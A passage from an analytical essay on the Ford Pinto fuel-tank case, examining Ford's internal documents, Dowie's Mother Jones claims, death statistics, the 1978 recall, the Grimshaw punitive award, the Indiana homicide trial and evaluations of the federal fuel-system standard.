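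Ford's engineers had expected to move the tank above the axle on every model from 1974. After seven more crash tests, they thought this was probably unnecessary and a stronger rear structure might be enough. They still believed most cars might also need a flak suit (a rubber cover similar to the carcass of a tyre) or a bladder inside the tank. One flak suit would cost $4 per car, and two suits or a bladder would cost $8.

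They recommended leaving this protection off all affected cars until 1976, while designing the cars with space for it. The delay would save $10.9 million in 1974 and 1975. The court gives the figure as $20.9 million elsewhere in its opinion, but the passage it quotes from the report has $10.9 million.

At $4 to $8 a car, a saving of $10.9 million would require 1.4 to 2.7 million cars. Ford built about 770,000 Pintos in those two years, so much of the saving would have come from other models. The document also included plans to spend money on safety, with an estimated cost of $100 million to meet the federal standards between 1973 and 1976. Ford complained that Grimshaw's lawyer had presented the $100 million to the jury as money saved.

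The delay did not cause Grimshaw's burns, because even under the earlier schedule the flak suits would have arrived in 1974, two years after his accident. But the review shows that by April 1971 managers had an estimate of what protecting the tank would cost and a proposal to postpone that protection to save money. The court found it reasonable to infer that they postponed it to increase profits.

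The review does not estimate how many people might burn during the delay, unlike the better-known cost-benefit memo of 1973, which put a dollar value on burn deaths.

### Copp's testimony

Copp had been the Ford executive in charge of crash testing. He testified that the company's top managers approved the Pinto knowing that its tank could rupture at low speeds, that people could die as a result, and that fixing the design would cost very little. He said they went ahead because omitting or delaying the fixes saved money.

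He also described private conversations from the development period. In late 1968 or early 1969, an engineer who evaluated the car's cost and weight raised concerns with him about the fuel system, and the chief chassis engineer later did the same. Both complained that management would not change the design if it cost money.

Copp had reason to resent Ford, which forced him into early retirement in 1976. He said it was for speaking out about safety, while Ford cited unexplained absences and poor work. His concern about safety was not new, since he had earlier testified to a Senate committee about the unsafe design of General Motors' Corvair. But Lee and Ermann report that he did not conclude until 1977 that a tank above the axle would have made the Pinto safer.

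Other evidence supports Copp on what managers knew. His successor, a Ford witness named Kennedy, admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command. Ford's own chassis and vehicle engineers had requested two of the crash tests to make the case for moving the tank. On 23 September 1970, less than two weeks after the launch, Ford's chassis office wrote that the Pinto was the "car line with most difficulty in achieving compliance" with the proposed federal standard. It added that Ford had no plans to move the tanks on future models.

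What Iacocca himself knew is less clear. The court said the officials who approved the car knew the test results, and he gave the final approval. But in its detailed discussion of the evidence, the court relied on MacDonald and Robert Alexander, the vice president for car engineering, who had admitted to Copp that he knew. One engineer told Mother Jones that nobody took the problem to Iacocca because "that person would have been fired". If that is true, Iacocca may have known less than the court inferred, though he would be to blame for making people afraid to tell him.

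There is less evidence about motive. It comes mainly from Copp, the two engineers he quoted and what the jury could infer from exhibit 125. It shows that cost influenced the decisions, but it does not rule out Ford's claim that its engineers also had technical doubts.

### Ford's defence

Ford's strongest point was that small American cars of the time commonly had the tank behind the axle, and no federal rule covered rear impacts. The appeal court held that industry custom was irrelevant to whether the car was defective, though custom helps explain why experienced engineers were not more alarmed. Custom is a weaker excuse for the Pinto's unusually small crush space, and Ford knew how to build a small car with the tank above the axle, as it had done with the Capri.

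The over-axle tank would not work in the hatchback or the station wagon that Ford planned to sell alongside the original sedan. MacDonald also thought it more dangerous in real accidents, because it would be closer to the passengers and luggage could puncture it. His father had died in a fuel fire after a collision in a Model A Ford. The crash tests favoured the over-axle tank, but they did not measure the risk from luggage.

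Engineers had doubts about other changes too. Some feared that a flexible, foam-like tank, which had not leaked in 30-mile-per-hour crashes, might melt. Others expected rubber bladders to cause trouble in everyday use. Copp replied that Ford had been testing a bladder since 1967 and that United States Steel had built one that survived a crash into a wall at up to 30 miles per hour. At the trial, witnesses disagreed about whether bladders were practical in the early 1970s.

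Ford's engineers also considered the tests inconclusive. According to Lee and Ermann, they were still working out how to conduct such tests, and the stated purpose of a November 1970 Ford report was to develop a test procedure. Some engineers thought few real collisions would be as severe as hitting a wall. This was a fair objection to relying on the fixed-barrier results, but two of the modified Capris had leaked when a moving barrier hit them.

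Lee and Ermann argue that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle, and that the Pinto resulted from separate departments following their usual practices. This is plausible for the launch, when the warnings came from modified cars and the design resembled those of competitors. It fits the following year less well, because by April 1971 Ford had seen the bolts puncture the tank of a real Pinto. At a meeting chaired by a vice president, the company considered protection costing $4 to $8 a car and, according to the court, postponed it.

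## How much of the popular account of the Pinto is true?

The Pinto became infamous because of a memo in which Ford supposedly worked out that paying burn victims would cost less than an $11 repair. The journalist Mark Dowie publicized the memo in Mother Jones in August 1977. Exhibit 125 is a different document, and few people outside the courts have heard of it.

Dowie claimed that fires in Pintos had killed at least 500 people, and perhaps 900, who would otherwise have escaped serious injury. He wrote that Ford knew about the danger from its crash tests but did not change the fuel tank, because a cost-benefit analysis that valued a human life at $200,000 showed that a safer design would cost more than it was worth. He also said the company had spent eight years fighting a federal standard that would have forced it to make the tank safer.

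Dowie's main example was a woman he called Sandra Gillespie, who burned to death after her new Pinto stalled and another car hit it. He changed the names for legal reasons and placed the crash in Minneapolis. Otherwise, his account matches the crash that killed Lilly Gray and burned Richard Grimshaw so closely that he was almost certainly describing it.

The court record largely supports Dowie's account of the crash tests, except that the tests before launch used modified versions of other cars. His claims about the memo and the number of deaths are much less reliable.

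### What the memo calculated

Two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, wrote the memo in 1973. They estimated what the country would gain if every new vehicle leaked less fuel when it rolled over. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* reproduces their figures:

| Harm avoided | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
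| Burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |

Making the change to 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, at $11 each, would cost about $137 million. That was nearly three times the benefit, so by this reckoning the government should not require the change.

The memo concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The heading above the figures refers to the "static rollover test", in which testers slowly turn a vehicle over and measure how much fuel escapes. Dowie wrote that the $11 change would also have kept tanks from breaking in rear-end crashes, but nothing in the figures supports this.

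It was also not about the Pinto in particular. The 12.5 million vehicles were roughly what all manufacturers sold in the United States in a year. Ford built about 485,000 Pintos in 1973, less than 4 per cent of that, so most of the 180 people would have died in other vehicles.

The $200,000 came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, which had put the value of a life at $200,725 in 1972. Dowie reported this himself and added that the car industry had pressured the regulator to produce such a figure, though he cited no document to support this claim.

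This $200,000 was an estimate of what society loses when someone dies, not what Ford would have to pay the family. The calculation left out settlements, jury awards and lawyers' fees, so Ford could not have used it to find out whether fighting lawsuits was cheaper than repairing cars.

The memo also came too late to influence the Pinto's design. Grush and Saunby wrote it three years after the launch and more than a year after Gray's death. They wrote it for the regulator, as part of Ford's case against stricter fuel-system rules. Dowie himself reported that J. C. Echold, Ford's director of automotive safety, attached it to a letter to the Department of Transportation.

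The idea that Ford compared repairs with payouts probably comes from a different passage in Dowie's article, where he wrote that company accountants had found it more expensive to retool the factories and fit a rubber bladder than to pay the victims. He gave no source, and many readers assumed that the memo was the accountants' calculation. The mistake has lasted, and *Driven to Safety*, a report on how lawsuits have improved cars, says that Ford could have fixed the Pinto for as little as $11 but calculated that it was more profitable to let people be injured.

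### How easily the answer changes

Even as an argument about rollovers, the memo was weak. Its conclusion depended on a few doubtful numbers, and changing one or two of them is enough to reverse it:

| Assumptions | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's own figures | $49.5 million | $137.5 million |
| Ten serious injuries for every death | $158.1 million | $137.5 million |
| A life valued at $689,000 | $137.5 million | $137.5 million |
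| A repair costing $5.08 | $49.5 million | $63.5 million |
| A repair costing $5.08 and a life valued at $278,000 | $63.6 million | $63.5 million |

Grush and Saunby assumed one serious burn injury for each death. Andrew McGuire of the Northern California Burn Center told Dowie that the true figure was about ten injuries for each death. If so, the change would prevent 1,800 injuries instead of 180, and the benefits would exceed the costs.

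McGuire may also have been counting milder burns, which would be valued at less than $67,000 each. The memo's answer reverses only if there are more than about eight serious injuries per death. In 1983 federal analysts estimated that the fuel-system standard prevented 520 serious injuries and 400 deaths a year, a ratio much closer to Ford's, though later federal work cast doubt on their estimate of deaths. McGuire's objection makes the memo's answer uncertain but does not prove it wrong.

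The result depends just as much on the value assigned to a life. With Ford's other figures unchanged, the repair would have been worth making if preventing a death was valued at $689,000 or more. That is about $5 million in today's money, and in recent years the Department of Transportation has used a figure of more than $10 million. With that modern figure, the memo's other numbers would justify the rule that Ford was opposing.

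Dowie also disputed the $11 cost. He had a confidential Ford document that priced a bladder inside the tank at $5.08 per vehicle, and reports of two tests in which the bladder held the fuel. But even at $5.08, the cost would have exceeded Ford's claimed benefits. The two would have been roughly equal if the value of a life had also been raised to $278,000, Dowie's inflation-adjusted figure for 1977. The tests involved rear-end crashes, so they did not show whether a bladder would also solve the rollover problem.

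Pricing lives in this way is less sinister than Dowie made it sound. No safety rule can require every possible precaution, and a regulator that refuses to name a figure still implies one by what it requires. The better complaint is that Ford chose the estimates and had a stake in the answer. Its estimates of injuries and cost, the two that Dowie challenged, both favoured doing nothing.

### The fight over the standard

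Dowie's claim that Ford worked to delay the rear-impact standard is better supported. By his account, the company first argued that car fires were rare. When studies showed otherwise, it argued that rear-end collisions were rare, and then that the people who died in such fires had been killed by the impact. The regulator had to investigate each argument in turn. The standard first covered rear impacts in the 1977 model year, more than eight years after the process began.

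But Ford publicly supported the rule that the regulator proposed in January 1969, which would have required a car to survive being hit from behind by a moving barrier at 20 miles per hour. In August 1970 the regulator switched to a harsher test, in which the car was backed into a wall at the same speed, and announced that it eventually wanted to raise the speed to 30. Ford and other manufacturers objected. Ford then decided that all its cars would meet the milder test by 1973 even without a rule. According to *Polishing up the Pinto* (Danley, 2005), a paper on legal and moral blame in the case, that year Ford added the lengthwise steel members that the first Pintos had lacked.

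Even so, the delay in settling the rule mattered for people who already owned Pintos or were about to buy one. In October 1971 Ford officials had decided to hold back improvements until the government settled the rule, so by continuing to dispute it, the company prolonged its excuse for not making them.

### How many people died

Dowie did not explain how he arrived at his figure of at least 500 deaths. The regulator investigated after his article appeared and found that 27 people had died between 1970 and mid-1977 in Pintos that caught fire after being hit from behind.

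The count of 27 deaths is too high in one respect, because it includes people whom the impact would have killed anyway. Some of the collisions may also have been too violent for even the best fuel system of 1977. Dowie partly answered this argument by reporting that a growing number of bodies from burned cars had no cuts, bruises or broken bones, so those people had clearly died in the fire. But nobody has worked out how many of the 27 died from fire and how many from the impact.

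The count is too low in other respects. It leaves out everyone who survived with burns, as Grimshaw did, and everyone who died after mid-1977. It may also miss some early deaths, because the federal system for recording fatal accidents nationwide began only in 1975.

Later federal data allow a check of both figures. At Ford's criminal trial in 1980, the defence presented an exhibit showing that Pintos had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per year for every million cars on the road. Danley notes that the prosecution did not contest the data and later confirmed them. Ford's production figures imply that Pintos had spent roughly nine million car-years on the road by mid-1977 (one car-year is one car in use for one year). At the exhibit's rate, there would have been about 63 fatal accidents with fire in that time. These include front and side collisions, and crashes in which the fire killed nobody.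 Even if several people died in some of them, the number of deaths could not plausibly reach 500.

A separate Ford analysis of 1975–80 found 2.74 deaths per million Pintos per year in rear-end collisions with fire. (Danley gives this as a rate per million miles, which must be an error, because it would mean more deaths than occurred on all American roads.) Over nine million car-years this comes to about 25 deaths, close to the regulator's 27. The two figures may come partly from the same records, and the death rate may have been different in the early years, but the true number is probably a few dozen.

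Dowie may have been misled by exaggerated figures for car fires in general. He cited a research firm's estimate that more than 3,000 Americans burned to death in cars each year. Pintos made up 1.9 per cent of the cars on the road in 1975–76, and 1.9 per cent of 3,000 is 57 deaths a year, not far below the 70 a year that his total implies. The trial exhibit suggests only about 750 fatal accidents with fire a year among all American cars.

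### Was the Pinto worse than other small cars?

Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the best-known attempt to correct the story in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case", published in the Rutgers Law Review in 1991. He used federal data to compare deaths from all causes in seven small cars. Automobile and American Life's *The Ford Pinto* (2016), a blog post by a historian of cars who drove a Pinto happily for 11 years, reprints his results. The figures are deaths per million cars:

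| Car | 1975 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| AMC Gremlin | 274 | 315 |
| Chevrolet Vega | 288 | 310 |
| Datsun 510 | 294 | 340 |
| Ford Pinto | 298 | 322 |
| Toyota Corolla | 333 | 293 |
| Volkswagen Beetle | 378 | 370 |
| Datsun 1200/210 | 392 | 418 |

The Pinto was about 9 per cent safer than the average in 1975 and 5 per cent safer in 1976, excluding the slightly larger Datsun 510. Danley asks why nobody wrote about "VW Madness". Small differences in the table mean little, since the Corolla was clearly worse than the Pinto one year and better the next. The figures also don't account for drivers' mileage, age or habits. Even so, someone who replaced a Pinto with a Beetle in 1975 for fear of dying in a crash may well have increased that risk.

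However, these totals are almost useless for judging the fuel tank. Fire occurred in only about 4 per cent of fatal accidents, and only about 15 per cent of those were rear-end collisions. If the Pinto's rate of rear-end fire deaths had doubled, its total would have risen from about 300 to about 303, a change too small to notice in the table.

The figures for fatal accidents with any kind of fire are a little more relevant. The Pinto's rate was 7.0 per million, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. It did as well as the Vega and better than the Volkswagen and Datsun, but worse than the Toyota and the Dodge Colt.

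The dispute is about rear-end fires, and on these the Pinto did worse than average. It had 2.74 deaths per million cars, about 22 per cent more than the 2.24 for the other small cars. Schwartz himself warned against relying too heavily on this comparison. The Beetle had its engine at the back and its fuel tank elsewhere, so including it made the other cars look safer. But Pintos from the 1977 model year onwards had better protection, so including them made the Pinto look safer than the earlier cars that Dowie wrote about.

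With about two million Pintos on the road, the gap amounts to roughly one extra death a year, far fewer than most people would guess from the car's reputation. But this figure only compares the Pinto with its rivals, many of which also had the tank behind the axle. A cheap improvement might have saved more lives than that.

### The calculation Ford could have made

Neither the memo nor exhibit 125 compared the Pinto's own burn deaths with the cost of protecting its tank. A rough comparison is possible with hindsight. Ford built about 2.4 million Pintos for the 1971 to 1976 model years. Fitting them all with a shield between the axle housing and the tank, at the court's figure of $2.35 each, would have cost about $5.6 million. At $200,000 a life, 27 deaths come to $5.4 million.

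So a shield that prevented every one of those deaths would almost have paid for itself by mid-1977, before counting any burn injuries. The cars still had years of use ahead of them. If each lasted ten years and the death rate stayed at 2.74 per million, about 65 people would die, and a shield that saved only half of them would be worth making. The $15.30 package of structural changes is harder to justify on these terms because it would have cost about $36 million, against $13 million for 65 deaths, though it might also have prevented many injuries.

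Ford could not have known these death rates in 1970, but it could have estimated them, as it did for rollovers three years later. An honest cost-benefit analysis would probably have favoured at least the shield, even at the low value regulators then placed on a life.

### How the story formed

Lee and Ermann call the Pinto story a "landmark narrative", meaning one that people treat as the standard example of amoral corporate behaviour. They argue that it puts too much weight on decision-makers inside Ford and too little on the rest of the industry, the law and the regulator.

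The story took several years to catch on. In April 1974 a campaign group, the Center for Auto Safety, asked the regulator to recall the Pinto after lawyers told the group of three deaths and four serious injuries. The regulator decided there was too little evidence to open an investigation. In December 1976 the Washington Post ran an article headlined "Auto Maker Shuns Safer Gas Tank", but it had far less effect than Dowie's article eight months later.

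Much of Dowie's material came from people in conflict with Ford. According to Danley, lawyers preparing cases against the company gave information to the Center for Auto Safety, which passed it on to Dowie. Harley Copp, the former Ford executive who testified for Grimshaw, told Schwartz that he had also been a major source. These sources help explain why the article gave Ford's side so little space, though they do not make the documents any less genuine.

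Dowie and Ralph Nader presented the article at a press conference in Washington on 10 August 1977, and the magazine printed a coupon for readers to post to the regulator. Within days the regulator opened an investigation, and Lee and Ermann think the publicity forced it to. Ford replied in September with a news release giving quite different statistics, drawn from federal data, but by then the story was well established. In 1991 Twentieth Century Fox released the film *Class Action*, which Danley says borrows freely from the case.

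Lee and Ermann add that the Pinto had a transmission fault that could make it stall in traffic, and that this fault was also linked to 27 deaths. Hardly anyone remembers it, because a car that stalls is much less frightening than one that burns, and because Dowie had no memo about transmissions.

### What the revision leaves standing

Others have since exaggerated Schwartz's corrections. Overlawyered, a website critical of lawsuits, recommends his article as the best resource on the case. After a WardsAuto columnist mentioned exploding Pintos, a Ford manager who did not want to be named told the columnist that they were a myth, citing Schwartz. Schwartz did reject the idea that the Pinto was a "firetrap", but he acknowledged its poor record in rear-end fires and thought the court was right to hold Ford liable.

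Safety Research & Strategies (2016), a consultancy that investigates vehicle defects, criticised the writer Malcolm Gladwell for retelling the history of the Pinto without mentioning the memo. Its own description of the memo repeats the mistake about the cost of paying claims, but the memo does belong in the history because it shows how Ford argued against regulation. The consultancy is also right to resist Gladwell's suggestion that people would stop blaming car companies if they thought like engineers, since Ford's own engineers had worried about the fuel tank and proposed ways to protect it.

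The physical evidence of a weakness is also strong. In a test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a Datsun ran into the back of a parked 1973 Pinto at 38.5 miles per hour. The Pinto's differential housing tore a corner of the tank, which leaked more than a quart of fuel a minute. The Institute also found that a Vega's tank ruptured when a Plymouth Fury hit it at 39.8 miles per hour, but the Fury was far heavier than the Datsun. The regulator later ran tests that the Vega passed and the Pinto failed. Ford disputed the regulator's finding, but had to tell owners in 1978 that their cars posed an "unreasonable risk" of leaking fuel even in low-speed collisions.

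Dowie cited a federal consultant's report that Ford had made 24 per cent of the cars on American roads but 42 per cent of those whose tanks ruptured in collisions. These figures covered all Ford models, so they are only indirect evidence about the Pinto. They suggest that the company had a wider problem with fuel tanks, which would fit the April 1971 review, as it dealt with the whole range of cars.

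That review, exhibit 125, is much better evidence for Dowie's central accusation than the memo he made famous. The memo was about rollovers in every maker's vehicles, whereas the review proposed that Ford delay protection on its own cars to save money. According to the court, managers did delay it.

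## What did the recall, the courts and the fuel-system standard achieve?

In October 1971 Ford decided to hold back improvements to the Pinto's fuel system until the government settled its rear-impact rule. The rule took effect only with the 1977 models. The recall and the largest jury award came in 1978, after Ford had sold more than two million pre-1977 Pintos.

### Nine years to a rear-impact rule

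The first version of Standard 301 applied to cars built from January 1968 and covered only frontal crashes at 30 miles per hour. Most cars already met it, so it changed almost nothing. The cost was negligible, and two later studies found no difference in fires between cars built before and after it took effect. These findings appear in *Evaluation of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 301-75, Fuel System Integrity*, a review by a federal analyst, Parsons (1983).

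The government had meant to go further. In October 1967 the Department of Transportation announced plans to cover rear and side collisions and rollovers as well. In January 1969 it proposed a rear-impact test at 20 miles per hour for every new car from 1 January 1970. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Status Report* (1973) gives these dates under the headline "Fuel Tank Rule: A Study In Delay".

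If the government had kept to that date, Ford could not legally have launched the Pinto in September 1970 without passing the test. In an April 1971 review, Ford said its cars could meet a 20-mile-per-hour moving-barrier test with changes to the filler neck and "minor upgrading of structure". These changes might not have saved Lilly Gray, whose car was hit at a higher speed, but they would have protected people in slower collisions.

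In August 1970 the regulator switched to the harsher wall test, to be run at 20 miles per hour from January 1972 and at 30 from January 1973. Ford's chassis office thought this would probably mean moving the tank to a protected place, such as above the axle.

The manufacturers reasonably objected that few real collisions are as severe as hitting a wall. But Ford had publicly supported the 1969 proposal, so the regulator gave up a modest rule it could have adopted quickly for an ambitious one the industry could dispute for years.

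The regulator also chose to move slowly. William Haddon, the Institute's president and a former head of the agency, told a House hearing in 1973 that the agency's published plans showed no intention of applying the rule before September 1976, "if at all". He listed years of warnings. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had asked for safer fuel tanks in 1971. It repeated the request in 1972 after a collision at an estimated 15 to 20 miles per hour caused a fire. Later that year it said limiting fuel spills was "well within the state of the art".

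Haddon also showed films of six crash tests on 1973 models, including the test in which a Datsun tore a Pinto's tank. The struck car leaked fuel in all six. A Plymouth Fury and a Toyota Corona caught fire, but the Pinto did not. Leaking tanks were a problem throughout the industry, which is a good reason for a general standard.

In 1974 Congress lost patience, wrote the new requirements into law and barred the regulator from weakening them. New cars had to pass a rollover test from September 1975 and rear and side tests from September 1976. In the rear test, a barrier hit the car at 30 miles per hour, and the car was then allowed to leak no more than an ounce of fuel a minute.

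Engineers treated the final rule's test as roughly equivalent to backing the car into a wall at about 18 miles per hour. The rule was therefore tougher than the 1969 proposal but slightly milder than the first stage of the 1970 proposal. The manufacturers' objections had gained them an easier test and nearly five more years to prepare for it.

Once the standard existed, the regulator could act against a car just by showing that it failed the standard. A copy of a federal record, *NHTSA Recall #77V146000*, shows that in September 1977 Ford recalled 290,000 vehicles because their filler caps might not comply. Another such copy, *Mercury Recall*, describes an April 1978 recall of 284,000 vehicles, including the Bobcat, Mercury's version of the Pinto, because fuel could leak in a frontal crash. The Pintos built before September 1976 had broken no rear-impact rule, so the regulator had to show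 that their design was a safety defect.

### The recall

In 1974 the regulator turned down the Center for Auto Safety's request for a recall because it had too little evidence. It did not yet have a national file of fatal accidents to search for more cases, but it could have crash-tested a few Pintos, as it did three years later.

The regulator opened its investigation in August 1977, after the Mother Jones article. Its engineers then ran an unusually severe test, which Lee and Ermann describe in their study of the Pinto story, and Pintos burst into flames. The engineers drove a large Chevrolet into the back of the Pinto at 35 miles per hour, instead of using the usual flat barrier. They weighted the Chevrolet's nose so that it would slide under the Pinto's bumper and hit the tank. They also left the Chevrolet's headlights on as a source of sparks, and filled the tanks with petrol instead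 of the non-flammable fluid that testers normally used.

A test designed to produce a fire can't show how often fires happen on the road. But the weakness it exposed was real. Ford's own engineers had punctured a Pinto's tank in a much simpler test in 1970.

On 8 May 1978 the regulator told Ford that it had made an initial finding of a safety defect. Ford disagreed, but announced a recall on 9 June, days before a public hearing at which it could have argued its case. Its formal report to the regulator survives in *PE10-031 Docket Submission* (Ditlow, 2011) because the head of the Center for Auto Safety sent the government a copy decades later. Ford estimated that 1.4 million of the cars were still in use, slightly fewer than the 1.5 million usually quoted. The recall covered Pintos from 1971 to 1976 and Bobcats from 1975 and 1976, but not station wagons.

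Besides fitting the plastic shield and the longer filler pipe, dealers reinforced the straps that held the tank and replaced the inner part of the fuel cap. The work was free and took less than an hour. Ford told owners that the repair would "significantly reduce" the danger in low- to moderate-speed collisions but would not make their cars equal to the 1977 models.

Ford took three months to begin the repairs. According to Auto Recalls for Consumers' *1974 Ford Pinto Recall*, it notified owners on 22 August and asked them to contact a dealer on or after 11 September. Until then, people kept driving cars that the regulator considered dangerous, often without having heard from Ford.

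The recall probably saved few lives. At the rate in Ford's figures for 1975–80, 1.4 million Pintos would have accounted for about four deaths a year in rear-end collisions with fire. Even if every owner had brought the car in and every repair had worked, the recall would have prevented about 20 deaths over five years, along with some serious burns. An earlier recall would have prevented more deaths and injuries, because the cars would have had more years of use left.

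The recall also set a useful precedent that a maker can still have to fix a dangerous design even if it meets the standard. Ditlow sent in the old file because the Center wanted a recall of Jeep Grand Cherokees built between 1993 and 2004, many of which also had the tank behind the rear axle. He cited the Pinto because Ford had recalled it even though it met Standard 301 as it stood when the car was built. In 2013 Chrysler agreed to recall about 1.5 million older Jeeps, and fitted many of them with a tow hitch to shield the tank. But this also meant that, decades after the Pinto, a large company was still selling vehicles with the tank in the same exposed place.

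### The punitive award against Ford

The Grimshaw jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages in February 1978, three months before the defect finding. The trial judge thought the sum excessive because it was 44 times the boy's compensation. He gave Grimshaw a choice between $3.5 million and a new trial on the punitive damages. Grimshaw accepted the reduced award, and the California Court of Appeal upheld it.

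The appeal judges said that $3.5 million was approximately 0.005 per cent of Ford's net worth and 0.03 per cent of its 1976 income. Both percentages are too low by a factor of about ten. Ford was worth $7.7 billion and had earned $983 million after tax, so the correct figures are these:

| Punitive award | Share of Ford's net worth | Share of its 1976 income |
|---|---|---|
| $125 million (jury) | 1.6% | 12.7% |
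| $3.5 million (judge) | 0.045% | 0.36% |

Even with the correct figures, the reduced award came to less than a day and a half of Ford's profits. It seems to have been too small to deter, although the judges thought it was large enough and said that a company should not be able to write off punitive damages as a cost of doing business. The award was less than a third of the $10.9 million that Ford's engineers had expected to save by delaying protection for the fuel tank, and less than the $5.6 million or so that it would have cost to put a shield in every Pinto built for the 1971 to 1976 model years. One such award would not have made the shield financially worth fitting, though the prospect of several might have.

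The judges' comparison with official fines is more persuasive. Federal law then limited the penalty for a related series of safety violations to $800,000, and one of the California fines that Ford cited was $50. Ford argued that these limits showed the award was too high. The court replied that punitive damages were needed because such fines were so small.

Lilly Gray's husband and daughters were awarded $559,680 in compensation but no punitive damages, because California law did not allow them in a claim by relatives for wrongful death. The executor of her estate could have asked for them in a separate kind of claim, but the family had not brought one. So the court punished Ford for burning Richard Grimshaw but not for killing the driver beside him. A state law commission had warned in 1961 against letting a wrongdoer escape punishment because he had killed his victim "rather than only injured"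 him.

### The "conscious disregard" test

A California law dating from 1872 allowed punitive damages for "oppression, fraud, or malice". Ford argued that malice meant intending to injure someone, and nobody claimed that it had intended to injure its customers. The California Court of Appeal held that malice also included "conscious disregard" of the probability that one's conduct would injure others. To prove conscious disregard, a plaintiff had to show that the company knew of the probable danger and deliberately failed to avoid it.

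The trial judge told the jury to consider whether Ford disregarded the "possible results" of its conduct. Ford objected that almost any design carries some possible danger, and that a safer alternative nearly always exists. The appeal judges agreed that "probability" was the more accurate word, but decided the mistake had not affected the verdict.

The trial judge's wording came largely from a 1967 judgment against Richardson-Merrell, the company that had tried to sell thalidomide in the United States. That judgment used the phrase "reckless disregard", and a court in a later case suggested replacing "reckless" with "conscious". Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968. The judges in Grimshaw's case said that manufacturers had fair warning, from the 1967 judgment at the latest, that they might face punitive damages for knowingly exposing people to a dangerous product.

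The earlier case was about a cholesterol drug called MER/29. The California Court of Appeal's *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell Inc* describes how the company got it approved. In the first test on rats, all the females on a high dose died, and all had abnormal blood changes. A manager then ordered a laboratory technician, Beulah Jordan, to falsify the chart of a test on monkeys. She had to record false weights, continue the records of dead monkeys and add an animal that never existed. When she protested to her supervisor, he told her to "be quiet".

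The company put this chart in its application to the FDA in July 1959. The agency asked for longer tests on rats and dogs. Joseph Murray, who later pressed Frances Kelsey to approve thalidomide, answered that there had been no blood changes in the rats or monkeys, which was untrue. The company also did not report that 25 of 36 rats in another test developed cloudy eyes. The FDA approved the drug in April 1960, five months before the thalidomide application arrived.

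About 400,000 people took MER/29, and the company learned of 490 cases of cataracts. In April 1962 FDA officials arrived at its laboratories unannounced and took away the records of the animal tests. The drug was off the market by the end of May. Allen Toole, who had lost the natural lenses of both eyes, won $175,000 in compensation and $500,000 in punitive damages, but the trial judge halved the punitive damages.

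Pre-market approval failed in this case because the reviewers asked sensible questions and received false answers. The case for punishment was also much clearer than with the Pinto, because Merrell's staff forged evidence, while Ford's engineers recorded their crash tests accurately and sent the results to their superiors. Managers at both companies knew of a serious danger and kept selling the product.

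American courts disagreed on how to punish such conduct. Also in 1967, a federal appeals court in New York threw out a punitive award over MER/29. The judges worried that if hundreds of juries each punished the company for the same behaviour, the total could be ruinous. Ford raised a similar objection, and the California judges told it to wait until a second award was made.

### Why an Indiana jury acquitted Ford

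On 10 August 1978 a van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind on a highway in northern Indiana, and the fire killed two teenage sisters and their cousin. Ford had announced the recall two months earlier but did not write to owners until 12 days after the crash. A grand jury charged the company with reckless homicide, and it became the first American carmaker to stand trial for homicide over the design of a car.

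The prosecutors had a difficult case. The state law they relied on had taken effect on 1 July 1978, long after Ford designed and sold the car, so they had to show that Ford had been reckless in failing to warn owners or repair the cars during the 41 days before the crash. By then Ford was already preparing the recall. The judge also excluded most of the internal documents that had damaged Ford in California, many of which concerned earlier models.

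The defence concentrated on the speed of the collision. Prosecutors said the Pinto had been moving, so the van hit it at a relative speed of little more than 30 miles per hour. Two hospital workers called by Ford said the driver had told them before she died that her car had stopped. If so, the van hit it at about 50 miles per hour, and Ford argued that other small cars would also have leaked fuel at that speed.

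The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980 after four days of deliberation. Jurors do not have to give their reasons, but the doubt about the speed and the short period covered by the charge are enough to explain the verdict. The acquittal did not mean that the fuel tank was safe or that Ford had behaved well in 1970. A conviction would have brought a fine of at most $30,000, so the main penalty for Ford would have been damage to its reputation.

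### Did the standard save lives?

Glenn Parsons evaluated Standard 301 twice for the regulator and reached very different conclusions. In his 1983 study, he estimated that the mid-1970s requirements prevented 400 deaths and 6,500 car fires a year and cost $8.50 per car. In *Motor Vehicle Fires in Traffic Crashes*, Parsons (1990) put the cost at $9.70 per car and found 14 per cent fewer fires but no effect on deaths.

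The first study inferred the number of deaths from police records of crashes in Michigan between 1978 and 1980, rather than counting deaths before and after the rule. Among badly damaged cars, those built before the new rule caught fire in 10.1 of every 1,000 crashes and those built after it in 5.8, a reduction of 42.6 per cent.

Parsons then had to estimate how many deaths the fires had caused. Someone died in 11.3 per cent of the badly damaged cars that burned, but in only 1.6 per cent of those that did not. He concluded that without fire, about 86 per cent of the deaths in burning cars would not have happened. About 1,099 people a year were dying in cars that caught fire, and some 95 per cent of these deaths were in badly damaged cars. The calculation was therefore:

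1,099 × 0.8575 × 0.95 × 0.426 ≈ 381 deaths prevented

Less severe crashes added another 12, and he rounded the total to 400.

The 86 per cent is probably much too high. It assumes that crashes in the badly damaged category were equally violent whether or not the car burned. But the category was broad, and its most violent crashes were the most likely both to start a fire and to kill people by impact. The calculation therefore attributed to fire many deaths that the impact would have caused anyway.

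The 42.6 per cent is doubtful too, because the cars built before the rule were older, and cars become more likely to burn as their metal rusts and their fuel hoses crack. Parsons tried to allow for age in 1983 but found that it had no significant effect on fires. He later concluded that three years of data from one state were too little to study the effect properly.

By 1990 Parsons had records of 14.5 million vehicles in crashes in five states and nearly 700,000 vehicles in fatal crashes across the country. He could now check directly whether newer cars were less likely to burn in fatal crashes, and he found no significant difference. If the standard had been preventing 400 deaths a year, the effect should have been visible. Annual deaths in vehicles that caught fire had risen from about 1,300 in 1975 to more than 1,800 in 1988. He thought this was mainly because people were keeping their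 cars longer.

His explanation was that fatal crashes are usually too violent for the standard to help. The test speeds were 20 to 30 miles per hour, but about two-thirds of the fatal crashes with fire happened on roads with a speed limit of 50 or 55.

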